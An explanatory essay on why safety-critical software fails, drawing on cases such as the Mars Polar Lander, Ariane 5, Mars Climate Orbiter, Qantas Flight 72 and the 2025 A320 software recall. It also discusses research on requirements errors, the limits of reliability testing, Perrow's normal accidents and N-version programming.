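The Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, but NASA never heard from it after its descent. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The software had to shut the engines down within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust might tip the lander over.

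The sensors were known to sometimes signal a touchdown briefly when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, explained that the software accepted a signal as genuine if it lasted for two consecutive readings, as most of the false signals in tests did. The software was supposed to disregard any touchdown signal from before the last 40 metres of the descent, but it probably kept a false one in memory and shut down the engines when it began to act on touchdown data at 40 metres. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second at that height, and would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

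The error was the reverse of the one at Warsaw, where the aircraft was on the ground but the software's process model represented it as in the air.

This explanation is probable but not proven, because the lander sent no data during its descent. Casani chaired the review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board expressed "little doubt" about the cause but could not rule out others. Casani listed six plausible alternatives, including a heat shield pierced by a micrometeoroid and a landing site that no lander could have survived.

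If the board was right, the accident could have happened without any part breaking. JPL's reviewers found that the touchdown sensor should have worked electrically, although its design made it sensitive to noise. It is less clear whether the error was in the software's code or in its requirements. Casani testified that the logic for ignoring early signals was "not properly implemented", which sounds like a coding error. Leveson blames the requirements, which did not describe the false signals, so the designers did not allow for them. In the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's account, which reconciles the two, the software was required to ignore the false signals, but the requirement did not specify what they were like. The software therefore violated the requirement, and its designers lacked the detail they needed to meet it.

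Testing could still have caught the error. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that brief false signals would do no harm. Engineers also did not repeat a full test of the legs after correcting some wiring.

JPL had one more chance to catch the problem after it lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999. It asked more than 50 senior specialists to look for ways the landing could fail. Using a fault tree, an old method of analysis, they identified the premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. But the manufacturer's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns. That description was wrong, and the lander was lost as a result.

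### What 55 incidents show

The broadest evidence on how software goes wrong comes from Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, who classified 55 significant incidents from 1962 to 2023. Of these, 31 involved spaceflight and the rest came from other fields, including aircraft, medical machines and computer networks.

Her main distinction is between silence and wrong output. Software is silent if it crashes or otherwise stops sending commands. It produces wrong output if it keeps running but does the wrong thing. Silence is easier to detect, since a simple timer can raise an alarm when an expected signal does not arrive. Prokop found:

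- Wrong output in 85% of incidents and silence in 15%.
- Missing code in 40%, meaning that the program had no instructions for the situation it met.
- Faulty commands or sensor inputs in 26%.
- Conditions that she considers "unknown unknowns", such as poorly understood physics or highly unusual inputs, in at least nine incidents.

These categories overlap. The Moscow crash, for example, counts as wrong output, missing code and an unknown unknown. The Mars Polar Lander counts as wrong output and missing code, and the Therac-25 only as wrong output. Among the wrong-output cases, rebooting would have helped only with a Patriot missile battery in 1991, whose timing error grew the longer the system ran.

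*Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, which uses the same data, reports that only 18% of the incidents were traditional programming errors. This fits the view that software that follows the wrong instructions is more dangerous than software that crashes or contains a typing mistake. However, Prokop chose the incidents for their significance rather than at random, and her list omits the Warsaw accident, so her percentages may not hold for software in general.

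The categories also depend heavily on judgement. "Wrong output" includes cases in which people sent a spacecraft a bad command and its software carried it out. Prokop acknowledges that identifying "missing code" benefits from hindsight and that "unknown unknowns" is a highly subjective category. The Moscow crash is a questionable example of an unknown unknown, because very similar logic had kept an A320's reversers shut 19 years earlier. Missing code is also not the same as a requirements error, because a programmer can forget to write code that the specification demands, and code that is present can follow a bad specification.

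In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), the computer scientist Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft most often arose because the written requirements differed from what the system needed, or because developers misunderstood how the software had to work with the rest of the spacecraft.

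Lutz's study is better evidence than Prokop's about what goes wrong during development, because Lutz examined a large set of errors and Prokop chose well-known incidents. But the errors Lutz examined came from only two spacecraft, and engineers found them in late tests of the combined system, before they caused any loss. Earlier tests of each part would already have removed many simple coding errors, so requirements errors look more common in the study than they were over the whole project.

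Leveson's own study of five spacecraft losses had similar findings. In all five, the software did something wrong instead of stopping, and in most cases the parts met their specifications. But she chose accidents that involved software, and all three studies rely largely on spacecraft, which are often one of a kind and hard to test under real conditions. Requirements errors may be less dominant in a car model that millions of people drive every day.

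Software accounts for a minority of failures, at least in spaceflight. Estimates in the studies that *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* reviews range from 3% to 33%, and most are close to 10%.

### Is a requirements error just a design failure?

A sceptic could object that this is a dispute about words, because an aircraft that cannot brake properly on a wet runway is badly designed, and engineers have always produced some bad designs. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* raises the same problem. Software that follows a specification that is wrong for the situation could count as a software failure, a design fault, both or neither, and engineers have no commonly accepted way to classify it.

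A requirements error is a kind of design failure, so "nothing has failed" is true only if "failure" means that a part stopped meeting its specification. Such errors can also occur without a computer, as when a bridge designer underestimates the wind.

The distinction is still useful because it rules out some remedies. At Warsaw, a second computer with the same program would also have blocked the reversers. A more reliable weight sensor would have given the same correct reading, that one side carried no weight, and a perfect programmer would have written the same rule. Only a different rule, or a different way of detecting a landing, would have changed what the software did. By contrast, better programming would have prevented at least the last three Therac-25 overdoses.

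Hindsight is a more serious problem, because after any accident someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. If that were enough to show a requirements error, every accident would count as one and the term would explain nothing. A stricter test is whether the people who wrote the specification could reasonably have known about the dangerous situation.

The Mars Polar Lander easily passes this test, because engineers already knew about the false signals. The Moscow accident also passes, given what had happened at Warsaw. The Warsaw accident is less clear. Designers should expect wet runways and crosswinds, but a nine-second gap between the two sets of wheels touching down is unusual, and the designers had good reason to make the condition for reverse thrust strict. The Therac-25's programming errors don't pass, because they were errors in the code. But AECL's decision to rely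 on that code without the old interlocks passes, because the company had already built a machine that kept them.

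## How does growing complexity turn into risk?

The amount of code that can contain errors has kept growing. NASA (2009) found that its flight software, the programs that run on board spacecraft, was growing tenfold every ten years in some parts of the agency. In US military aircraft, software provided 8% of the functions available to pilots in 1960 and 80% in 2000. Over the same period, the code grew from 1,000 lines in the F-4A fighter to 1.7 million in the F-22.

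Tenfold growth per decade means that the code doubles about every 3.0 years, and the growth from the F-4A to the F-22 means a doubling every 3.7 years. The aerospace research group AVSI, in *Exponential Growth of System Complexity*, gives a similar figure, about four years, for civil and military aircraft over at least five decades. The share of pilots' functions doubled about every 12 years, but it can't double again from 80%. Individual cases from the two sources vary more than the averages:

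| Software | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors cars | 1990–2010 (projected) | 100-fold | 3.0 years |
| Airbus A310 to A320 | 1983–1988 | Twofold | 5 years |
| Boeing 757 to 777 | About ten years from 1982 | 21-fold | 2.3 years |

Code grows because engineers give it more to do, and it may not grow otherwise. Three of the organisations in NASA's study showed no trend in code size. One was the Goddard Space Flight Center, where many science missions resemble one another and programs ranged from 28,400 to 149,500 lines between 1997 and 2009. Code size was also flat, at about 550,000 lines, across the last three of the robotic missions behind the tenfold figure, from 2003 to 2005.

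More recent figures tend to count something other than lines of code. According to Airbus' *The advent of the software-defined aircraft* (2026), the shared computer systems on aircraft such as the A350 typically manage 20 to 30 functions, including cockpit displays and engine control. Airbus is now developing computers that could each run dozens. This suggests the growth is continuing, but nobody can convert functions into lines of code to extend the older trend.

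### What a line count leaves out

Lines of code are a poor measure of complexity because a short program can be much harder to follow than a long one. Counts also vary because some engineers include comments, code libraries or automatically generated code, and others leave them out. NASA puts the F-22 at 1.7 million lines in one place and 2.5 million in another. For the F-35, a newer fighter, it cites 5.7 million, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the aircraft would eventually have 19 million.

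NASA's study defines complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify, so it depends partly on the people involved. A control program that baffles one engineer may look orderly to another who knows control theory. Complexity can also shrink as methods improve. According to the study, engineers have learned to build programs a thousand times larger than those of 1968, and much of what once seemed complex has become routine. Complexity has therefore not grown in proportion to the amount of code.

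The study also separates essential functionality, which the requirements demand, from incidental complexity, which comes from choices about how to build the system. For example, a lander that has to touch down on Mars without help from Earth needs something on board to control the descent. Engineers can move that work from software to hardware, but they can't remove it without changing the mission. Better design can reduce incidental complexity, such as a confusing program structure or a commercial software package full of features nobody needs.

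Some simplifications only move complexity elsewhere. If managers leave a defect unfixed because the ground crew can work around it, the program stays simpler, but the crew has to remember the workaround for the rest of the mission. NASA warns that operators are more likely to make mistakes as these workarounds accumulate.

### Interactions, defects and the limits of testing

Complexity creates risk partly because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and 100 parts can form 4,950. On some spacecraft, the antenna can't point at Earth while the camera points at its target, and the small thrusts that turn the spacecraft also change its course. An engineer who works on only one part could easily miss its effects on the others.

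Designers can rule out most interactions. If they sort 100 parts into ten groups of ten, and let each pair of groups interact only through one controlled connection, they have 495 pairs to check instead of 4,950. But software makes it easy to add connections, and each one may look harmless to the person adding it.

Defects are another source of risk. Even at the low rate mentioned earlier, one defect per 10,000 lines, a million-line program has about 100. If the program grows tenfold, programmers have to leave a tenth as many defects per line to keep the total the same. Defects can also combine, and 100 defects form 4,950 possible pairs. NASA recommends random testing, which doesn't depend on testers' habits, and barriers that stop an error in one part of a program from spreading.

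More code can add defects without causing more accidents. Terrain warning systems added code to airliners, and presumably defects too, but far fewer crews now fly into the ground.

Testing can't determine whether the remaining defects are dangerous, at least not to the standard regulators and engineers want for critical functions. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long such tests would take. In its model, a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, so the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT).

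To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per billion hours, engineers need a test that a system exactly at that limit would have only a 5% chance of passing. If the test requires T hours without a failure, solving e^(−T/1,000,000,000) = 0.05 gives about 3 billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years, and any significant change to the software would mean starting again.

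Fixing errors as they appear takes too long to make software reliable enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers repeatedly tested and repaired six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If improvement continued at the same pace, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years of testing.

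The problem is smaller for software that rarely receives input. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, but Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would need only a little over a year to test a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all.

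This limit on testing applies to small programs as well as large ones, because the calculation doesn't depend on what is inside the program. The main alternative to testing is to read through the program or prove mathematically that it meets its specification. For a short program, this can give engineers good reason to trust it without billions of hours of testing. It is much harder with a million lines of code, so the limit on testing is more serious for complex programs.

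Still, a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. Butler and Finelli predicted that, without a major change in methods, "major disasters are almost certain to occur with increasing frequency", but fatal accidents in airline travel became much rarer. Methods did improve after 1993, though probably not enough to make failure rates of one in a billion hours testable.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

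The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems, unexpected interactions make accidents inevitable. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a small local fault led to serious damage because the operators misunderstood what was happening. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) summarise and criticise his theory in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

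Perrow used two properties to judge how prone a system is to accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that people can't see or can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack to recover. For example, a five-minute train delay makes a traveller miss a connection if they have three minutes to change trains, but not if they have half an hour.

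If a system is complex but loosely coupled, operators have time to work out what is going on. If it is tightly coupled but simple, they can plan their response in advance. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, a problem can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called the result a "normal accident", meaning that it follows from the nature of the system, not that it happens often.

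Perrow also doubted that safety devices could solve the problem, because each one adds complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

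Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including US air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. They found that these organisations put safety first, pay close attention to small problems, learn from near misses and let the people with the most expertise make decisions, whatever their rank. They argued that other organisations could also avoid the kind of accidents Perrow described by doing the same.

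Dulac and colleagues think both sides are wrong. They object to the high-reliability research mainly because the organisations it studied don't run the kind of system Perrow meant. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, because controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how those sectors interact and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that staff in these organisations knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is true of few people who build a new spacecraft.

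The definition of a high-reliability organisation is also weak. Roberts included any organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. If every second counts as an opportunity for disaster, a chemical plant has 86,400 opportunities a day, so a plant with an accident every day could still qualify.

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding spare parts or backup systems. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, loosen the coupling or remove unnecessary complexity, and these measures often make a system simpler. Engineers also do not have to foresee every accident. For example, a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without knowing all the ways the ship might sink.

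In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues add that accident records don't fit Perrow's classification. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He put manufacturing among the simple, loosely coupled ones, yet many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates.

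This is good evidence against using his two properties to rank whole industries by risk. It is weaker evidence against the idea that accidents are inevitable, because accidents can be rare and still be inevitable. If airlines have one unforeseeable crash in every 10 million flights and operate 35 million flights a year, they should expect three or four such crashes a year.

A more basic weakness is that Perrow, as he admitted, may have inferred how complex and tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, and then looked for evidence to match. His critics risk doing the same when they call air traffic control loosely coupled after seeing its good record, although they at least point to specific features of its design. A proper test would have engineers rate the complexity and coupling of many systems without knowing their accident records, and then compare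 the ratings with the records.

Until someone runs such a test, Perrow's two properties are more useful for guiding design than for predicting accidents. Leveson and colleagues accept that both properties make accidents more likely, other things being equal. But engineers choose how much of each to build in, usually by trading safety margins against efficiency, so two nuclear power stations that depend on the same physics can differ greatly in both properties.

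### Why a second program helps less than a second pump

Perrow's doubts about redundancy apply especially to software, because a spare copy of a program, unlike a spare pump, has the same errors as the original. To address this problem, some engineers from the 1970s onward proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own program from the same specification and the system acts on the answer that most of the programs give.

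If the programs fail independently, engineers could combine them into a system far more reliable than any one of them. Suppose three programs each give a wrong answer on one input in a million. There are three possible pairs, so two programs will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared their answers with those of another program, which had been thoroughly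 tested.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, the reported statistics imply that this would have happened in only about 126 cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the errors appeared in more than one program. Several students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Neither mistake came from the specification or from copying, so the students seem to have found the same parts of the problem hard.

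Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the students had worked too casually, that 200 test cases were too few, and that UCLA's own experiments had found few shared errors. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They added that the UCLA group had counted only identical errors in the code, but a voting system also breaks down when different errors make programs fail on the same input.

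The best evidence in the dispute came from a later NASA experiment with 20 programs. Its development method was close to the one UCLA recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. It also found that the programs did not fail independently. The critics' complaint about inexperienced programmers has some merit, but it does not explain this second result.

Extra versions reduced failures in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on an average of 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40, a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only one or two. In NASA's experiment, voting reduced failures 30-fold. The danger is that engineers will assume independence and claim a reliability hundreds of times better than the system has.

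Testing can't establish that it is safe to assume programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would then estimate the joint failure rate at about one in 33 million hours, over 300 times too low.

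Separate teams also don't protect against a wrong specification, because they all follow it. This matters a lot if requirements errors are as common in accidents as Leveson believes. Airbus plans to back up the computers in its future aircraft with different hardware and different code, and says that this diversity "eliminates any possibility of a single point of failure". It should help, but the experiments are a good reason to doubt that it eliminates every possibility.

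The method is attracting new interest because AI models have made programs much cheaper to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Cost used to be the main obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. But cheaper versions are not necessarily more independent. Programmers who never met made the same mistakes, and several programs from one AI model could easily do so too.

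Redundant versions of software also need additional software to compare them and select which one to use. Leveson describes flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in the tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. Almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

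The A330's flight computers rely on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It is usually 2 or 3 degrees in cruise, and if it becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The aircraft has three sensors for this angle and three data units of the same design, one for each sensor. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reports that each unit sends its readings to all three primary flight computers.

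The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reconstructs what went wrong:

1. The first data unit began to send brief false readings, or spikes, which the flight computers received as valid data. It was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another.
2. The computers normally used the average of the first two angle readings. If either differed greatly from the other two, they ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used a stored value instead.
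3. This rule dealt with single spikes, but it could not handle a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first. About two minutes after the trouble started, a false reading got through.
4. The computers' process model was now of an aircraft close to stalling, so they pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. The command lasted less than two seconds. They did it again, less severely, almost three minutes later.

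The other two data units worked normally throughout, so the computers had enough correct information to fly the aircraft safely, but their rule for combining the readings was flawed. Using the middle of the three readings would have excluded a spike from any single unit. The designers may have had a good reason not to, since two of the three sensors sit on the same side of the nose.

The accident began with a malfunctioning part, so it was a component-failure accident, but it also took a flawed rule and unlucky timing. Investigators know of two other flights on which a data unit developed the same fault, one of them by the same aircraft in 2006, and the aircraft did not pitch down on either flight.

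The A330's designers reviewed the flight control system, analysed its safety and tested it in simulations in the early 1990s, but they did not fully consider what frequent data spikes might do. The maker of the data units had not identified this type of fault. More testing would probably not have helped. The pitch-down was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Even a failure-free test of that length would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about one in 9 million hours.

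In one respect, the accident fits Perrow's theory well. Two small flaws combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and the aircraft reacted faster than its pilots could. But after investigators found the flaw, Airbus redesigned the rule to prevent a repeat, which supports his critics' view that engineers can remove whole classes of accident.

The aircraft also met its safety standard. Regulators allow a dangerous event if it is rare enough, and the ATSB concluded that one pitch-down in 28 million hours was within the limit for events that severe. To prevent such accidents, engineers would therefore need a stricter limit or a way to find design errors that doesn't depend on how often they cause harm.

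The ATSB never established what triggered the fault in the data unit. It considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, but had too little evidence to confirm this or rule it out. The same suspicion arose after a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down for four or five seconds on 30 October 2025. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French air accident investigation agency BEA, cites preliminary American data that the aircraft was probably switching from one flight control computer to another when it pitched down.

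A month later, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need, and that many of the roughly 6,000 jets in the A320 family might need a software fix, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). *Single event upset*, from the Belgian space weather centre SIDC, notes that no solar proton storm was under way during the incident, so most experts suspect a cosmic ray from outside the solar system.

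## Why do lessons from old technology fail to protect the new?

Airbus dealt with the A320 problem mostly by telling airlines to reinstall an older version of the software, which did not have the weakness. Experience with an old design is a form of protection, and engineers can lose it when they change the design. The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers discover many of a design's dangers only through accidents and near misses.
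2. This takes years of service, because serious faults seldom show themselves.
3. Manufacturers now change their products sooner, so they learn less from each one.
4. Some of what they have learned applies only to the old design and can mislead them about the new one.

Industries learn slowly from crashes because crashes are rare. Suppose a new airliner has a fault that causes one crash in 5 million flights. If 100 of these aircraft each make 2,000 flights a year, the fault has about a 4% chance of causing a crash in the first year and an 18% chance over five years. If the manufacturer replaced the design after five years, it would probably never learn of the fault and might repeat it. Near misses are more common than crashes, so an industry that studies them can learn faster.

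The evidence that products change sooner is weak. No study supports Leveson's figures on shortened development times, and they don't fit airliners, since airlines still buy versions of the A320, which entered service in 1988. But the software inside an airliner changes much faster than the airframe. A 2017 directive from European regulators required version L99 of the software in one A320 flight control computer, according to a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration. By early 2024, Airbus was offering version L104. An aircraft type that has flown for decades can therefore run software with almost no service history.

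### Steam engines and software

Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, compared software with the high-pressure steam engine, which engineers used before they understood it well. James Watt's steam engines ran at low pressure. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built smaller, more powerful high-pressure engines but knew little about why boilers burst. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated in 1848 that boiler explosions on American steamboats had killed 2,562 people since 1816. Experience with Watt's engines was of limited help, because a flaw that caused only a leak at low pressure could destroy a boiler at high pressure.

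Leveson wrote that computers had so far caused few accidents because engineers had shown restraint in using them to control dangerous machines. She warned that their use was now "increasing dramatically". If restraint had been the main protection, accidents should have become more frequent as it weakened. Airline accidents instead became less frequent, probably partly because the industry already had regulators, crash investigators and test pilots when software arrived. Early steamboats largely lacked such protections. Leveson's comparison of software with steamboats explains well how ignorance causes accidents, but it was a poor guide to how often airliners would crash.

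### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket shows how a good record can mislead engineers. On 4 June 1996, it veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The software that shut down both its guidance computers came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The computers belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system while the rocket stood on the launch pad, and its results meant nothing after lift-off. The Ariane 4's engineers had included it so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. The Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and could not use the feature at all, but according to Leveson its engineers kept it for "commonality". RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a page by a German research group, helps to reconstruct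 what followed:

1. After lift-off, the alignment function went on calculating a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster than on the Ariane 4.
2. The program tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be enormous, to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large.
3. The programmers had protected some conversions against this error, but not this one, so the computer halted, as its requirements specified.
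4. The backup computer had halted for the same reason just before the active one, which left the rocket without guidance.
5. The control system mistook an error message for flight data and steered the rocket off course.

Halting made sense when hardware failed, because a working spare could take over. Leveson quotes the investigators, who traced the halting rule to a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures".

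On the Ariane 4, the missing protection was harmless because that rocket could not reach the horizontal velocity that would cause the error. Its successful launches were evidence that the software worked, but only on the paths that rocket flew. Comparing those paths with the Ariane 5's planned path could have revealed the problem, but the project's partners had agreed to leave the planned path out of the requirements. The investigators gave no reason for this decision.

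The Ariane 4 flights were useful evidence about any part of the reused software that would receive the same inputs on Ariane 5. Leveson's conclusion that safe use of software in another environment "provides no information about its safety in the current one" is therefore too strong. But engineers can't tell which parts those are until they compare the old assumptions with the new conditions, so her practical advice to do a fresh safety analysis whenever anyone reuses software still holds.

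Engineers disagreed about what kind of error this was. The computer scientists Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that a different programming language would have prevented the loss by forcing programmers to deal with such errors. Gérard Le Lann argued that the loss was a failure of systems engineering and had little to do with software. Le Lann's explanation is more convincing, because the code was adequate for the Ariane 4 and became dangerous only when engineers moved it to a rocket that flew differently.

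RVS also cites the engineer Henry Petroski, who found that bridges often collapsed when builders extended a proven design rather than when they first tried it cautiously. If this holds for software, a technology may be most dangerous once it no longer seems new.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

The Ariane 5's engineers kept old code after its assumptions had stopped being true. The Mars Climate Orbiter's programmers changed old code and removed a protection they did not know was there. The loss of that spacecraft in September 1999 led JPL to order its late review of the Mars Polar Lander.

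The orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to shed built-up angular momentum, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated these pushes, and navigators used the results to work out the spacecraft's path. The program gave its results in English units, but the navigators' software was written for metric ones. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft reached Mars on a lower path than the navigators expected and was lost in the atmosphere.

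According to the developers' account, as summarised by Leveson, the program came from an earlier mission, Mars Global Surveyor, whose programmers had put the conversion factor inside an equation without labelling it clearly. The orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so its programmers replaced the equation with one from the thruster manufacturer, which removed the conversion. They tested the program against a hand calculation that contained the same error.

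The developers said the specification for the interface, where one program passes data to another, required metric units. The journalist James Oberg reported that JPL had never specified the units. Whoever was right, the earlier team had already solved the problem, but the next team received the solution without an explanation.

There were several chances to catch the error during the flight. Faulty file formats made the thruster data unusable for the first four months. Within a week of the repair, it became apparent that the data underestimated the effect of the firings. Navigators raised the discrepancies informally, but the project's managers never dealt with them. The operations team learned only long after launch that the spacecraft itself sent back data they could have compared with the ground program's results.

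NASA also lost a check on its contractors when it moved from "oversight" to "insight", with far fewer people monitoring their work. This may have seemed safe because JPL had successfully navigated spacecraft between planets for 30 years. Investigators found a widespread belief that "orbiting Mars is routine".

Leveson found the same pattern in the Titan rocket programme. After 1994, its managers halved their support for monitoring the development and testing of the rocket's upper-stage software, which they considered "mature, stable". In 1999, an engineer entered one constant incorrectly, and the rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit. A good safety record can therefore increase risk if managers use it to justify dropping the checks that helped produce it.

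### Do new aircraft crash more in their first years?

If lost experience is dangerous, new aircraft types should crash more often at first. The A320, the first fly-by-wire airliner of its generation, had four fatal accidents in its first five and a half years: at Habsheim in France in 1988, Bangalore in 1990, near Strasbourg in 1992 and Warsaw in 1993.

Airbus had delivered roughly 430 A320s by the end of 1993. If each made about 2,000 flights a year, the fleet had by then made some 2 million flights, with four fatal accidents, or about two per million. This is more than 20 times the 0.07 per million that Boeing gives for the type's whole service life. Flying in general was more dangerous then, so the aircraft's novelty explains only part of the gap. Four accidents are also too few to give a precise rate. They are compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 5 per million, a range that includes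 the average for second-generation jets.

Most later types had a much better start in airline service:

| Type | Entered airline service | First airline accident that killed someone on board | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 | April 1988 | June 1988 | 2 months |
| Airbus A330 | January 1994 | June 2009 | 15 years |
| Boeing 777 | June 1995 | July 2013 | 18 years |
| Airbus A380 | October 2007 | None by the end of 2025 | – |
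| Boeing 787 | October 2011 | June 2025 | Nearly 14 years |
| Airbus A350 | January 2015 | None by the end of 2025 | – |
| Boeing 737 MAX | May 2017 | October 2018 | 17 months |

The table leaves out test flights, including a crash that killed all seven people on board an A330 at Toulouse in June 1994, five months after the type entered service. The dates also don't account for the number of flights, and the A380's clean record means less than the 777's because airlines have operated only about 250 of them. Still, new types do not always crash more at first. The A330 and the 777 arrived after engineers had several years of experience with fly-by-wire airliners, so some lessons probably did carry over. Among the later types, only the 737 MAX had an early fatal accident in airline service, and it extended a 1960s design and was certified under the old type certificate. That fits Petroski's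 observation about bridges, although one aircraft type is weak evidence for a general rule.

A ten-year average for a generation of jets would hide a brief rise in the accident rate when a new type enters service. For fourth-generation jets, the ten years ending in 2025 begin long after the A320's first accidents. Even a recent rise might not show. Suppose the established types in a generation make 150 million flights in ten years, with six fatal accidents, and a new type makes a million flights, with two. The new type's rate is 50 times as high, but it raises the generation's average only from 0.04 to 0.05 per million flights.

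### The A320 software recall

New software can bring the risks of a new design to an aircraft that has flown for decades. L104, the A320 software that Airbus recalled in November 2025, was a safety upgrade. It runs on the elevator aileron computers, which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. After certain failures, an A320 switches to simpler control rules called alternate law, in which its usual protections are reduced or lost. L104 limited how far a pilot could raise the nose in alternate law, and kept other protections working after some failures that used to disable them. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) gives its purpose as reducing the threat of loss of control in flight.

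Four weeks after the JetBlue A320 pitched down, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) instructed airlines to return to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus had found that one type of computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran L104 but not earlier versions. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

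The repair was quick for most aircraft. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft of these types on the US register needed it, and that each would take three hours' work. But about 1,000 older jets worldwide needed new hardware, according to people who spoke to Fortune. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that, within days, fewer than 100 of the potentially affected aircraft still needed the work.

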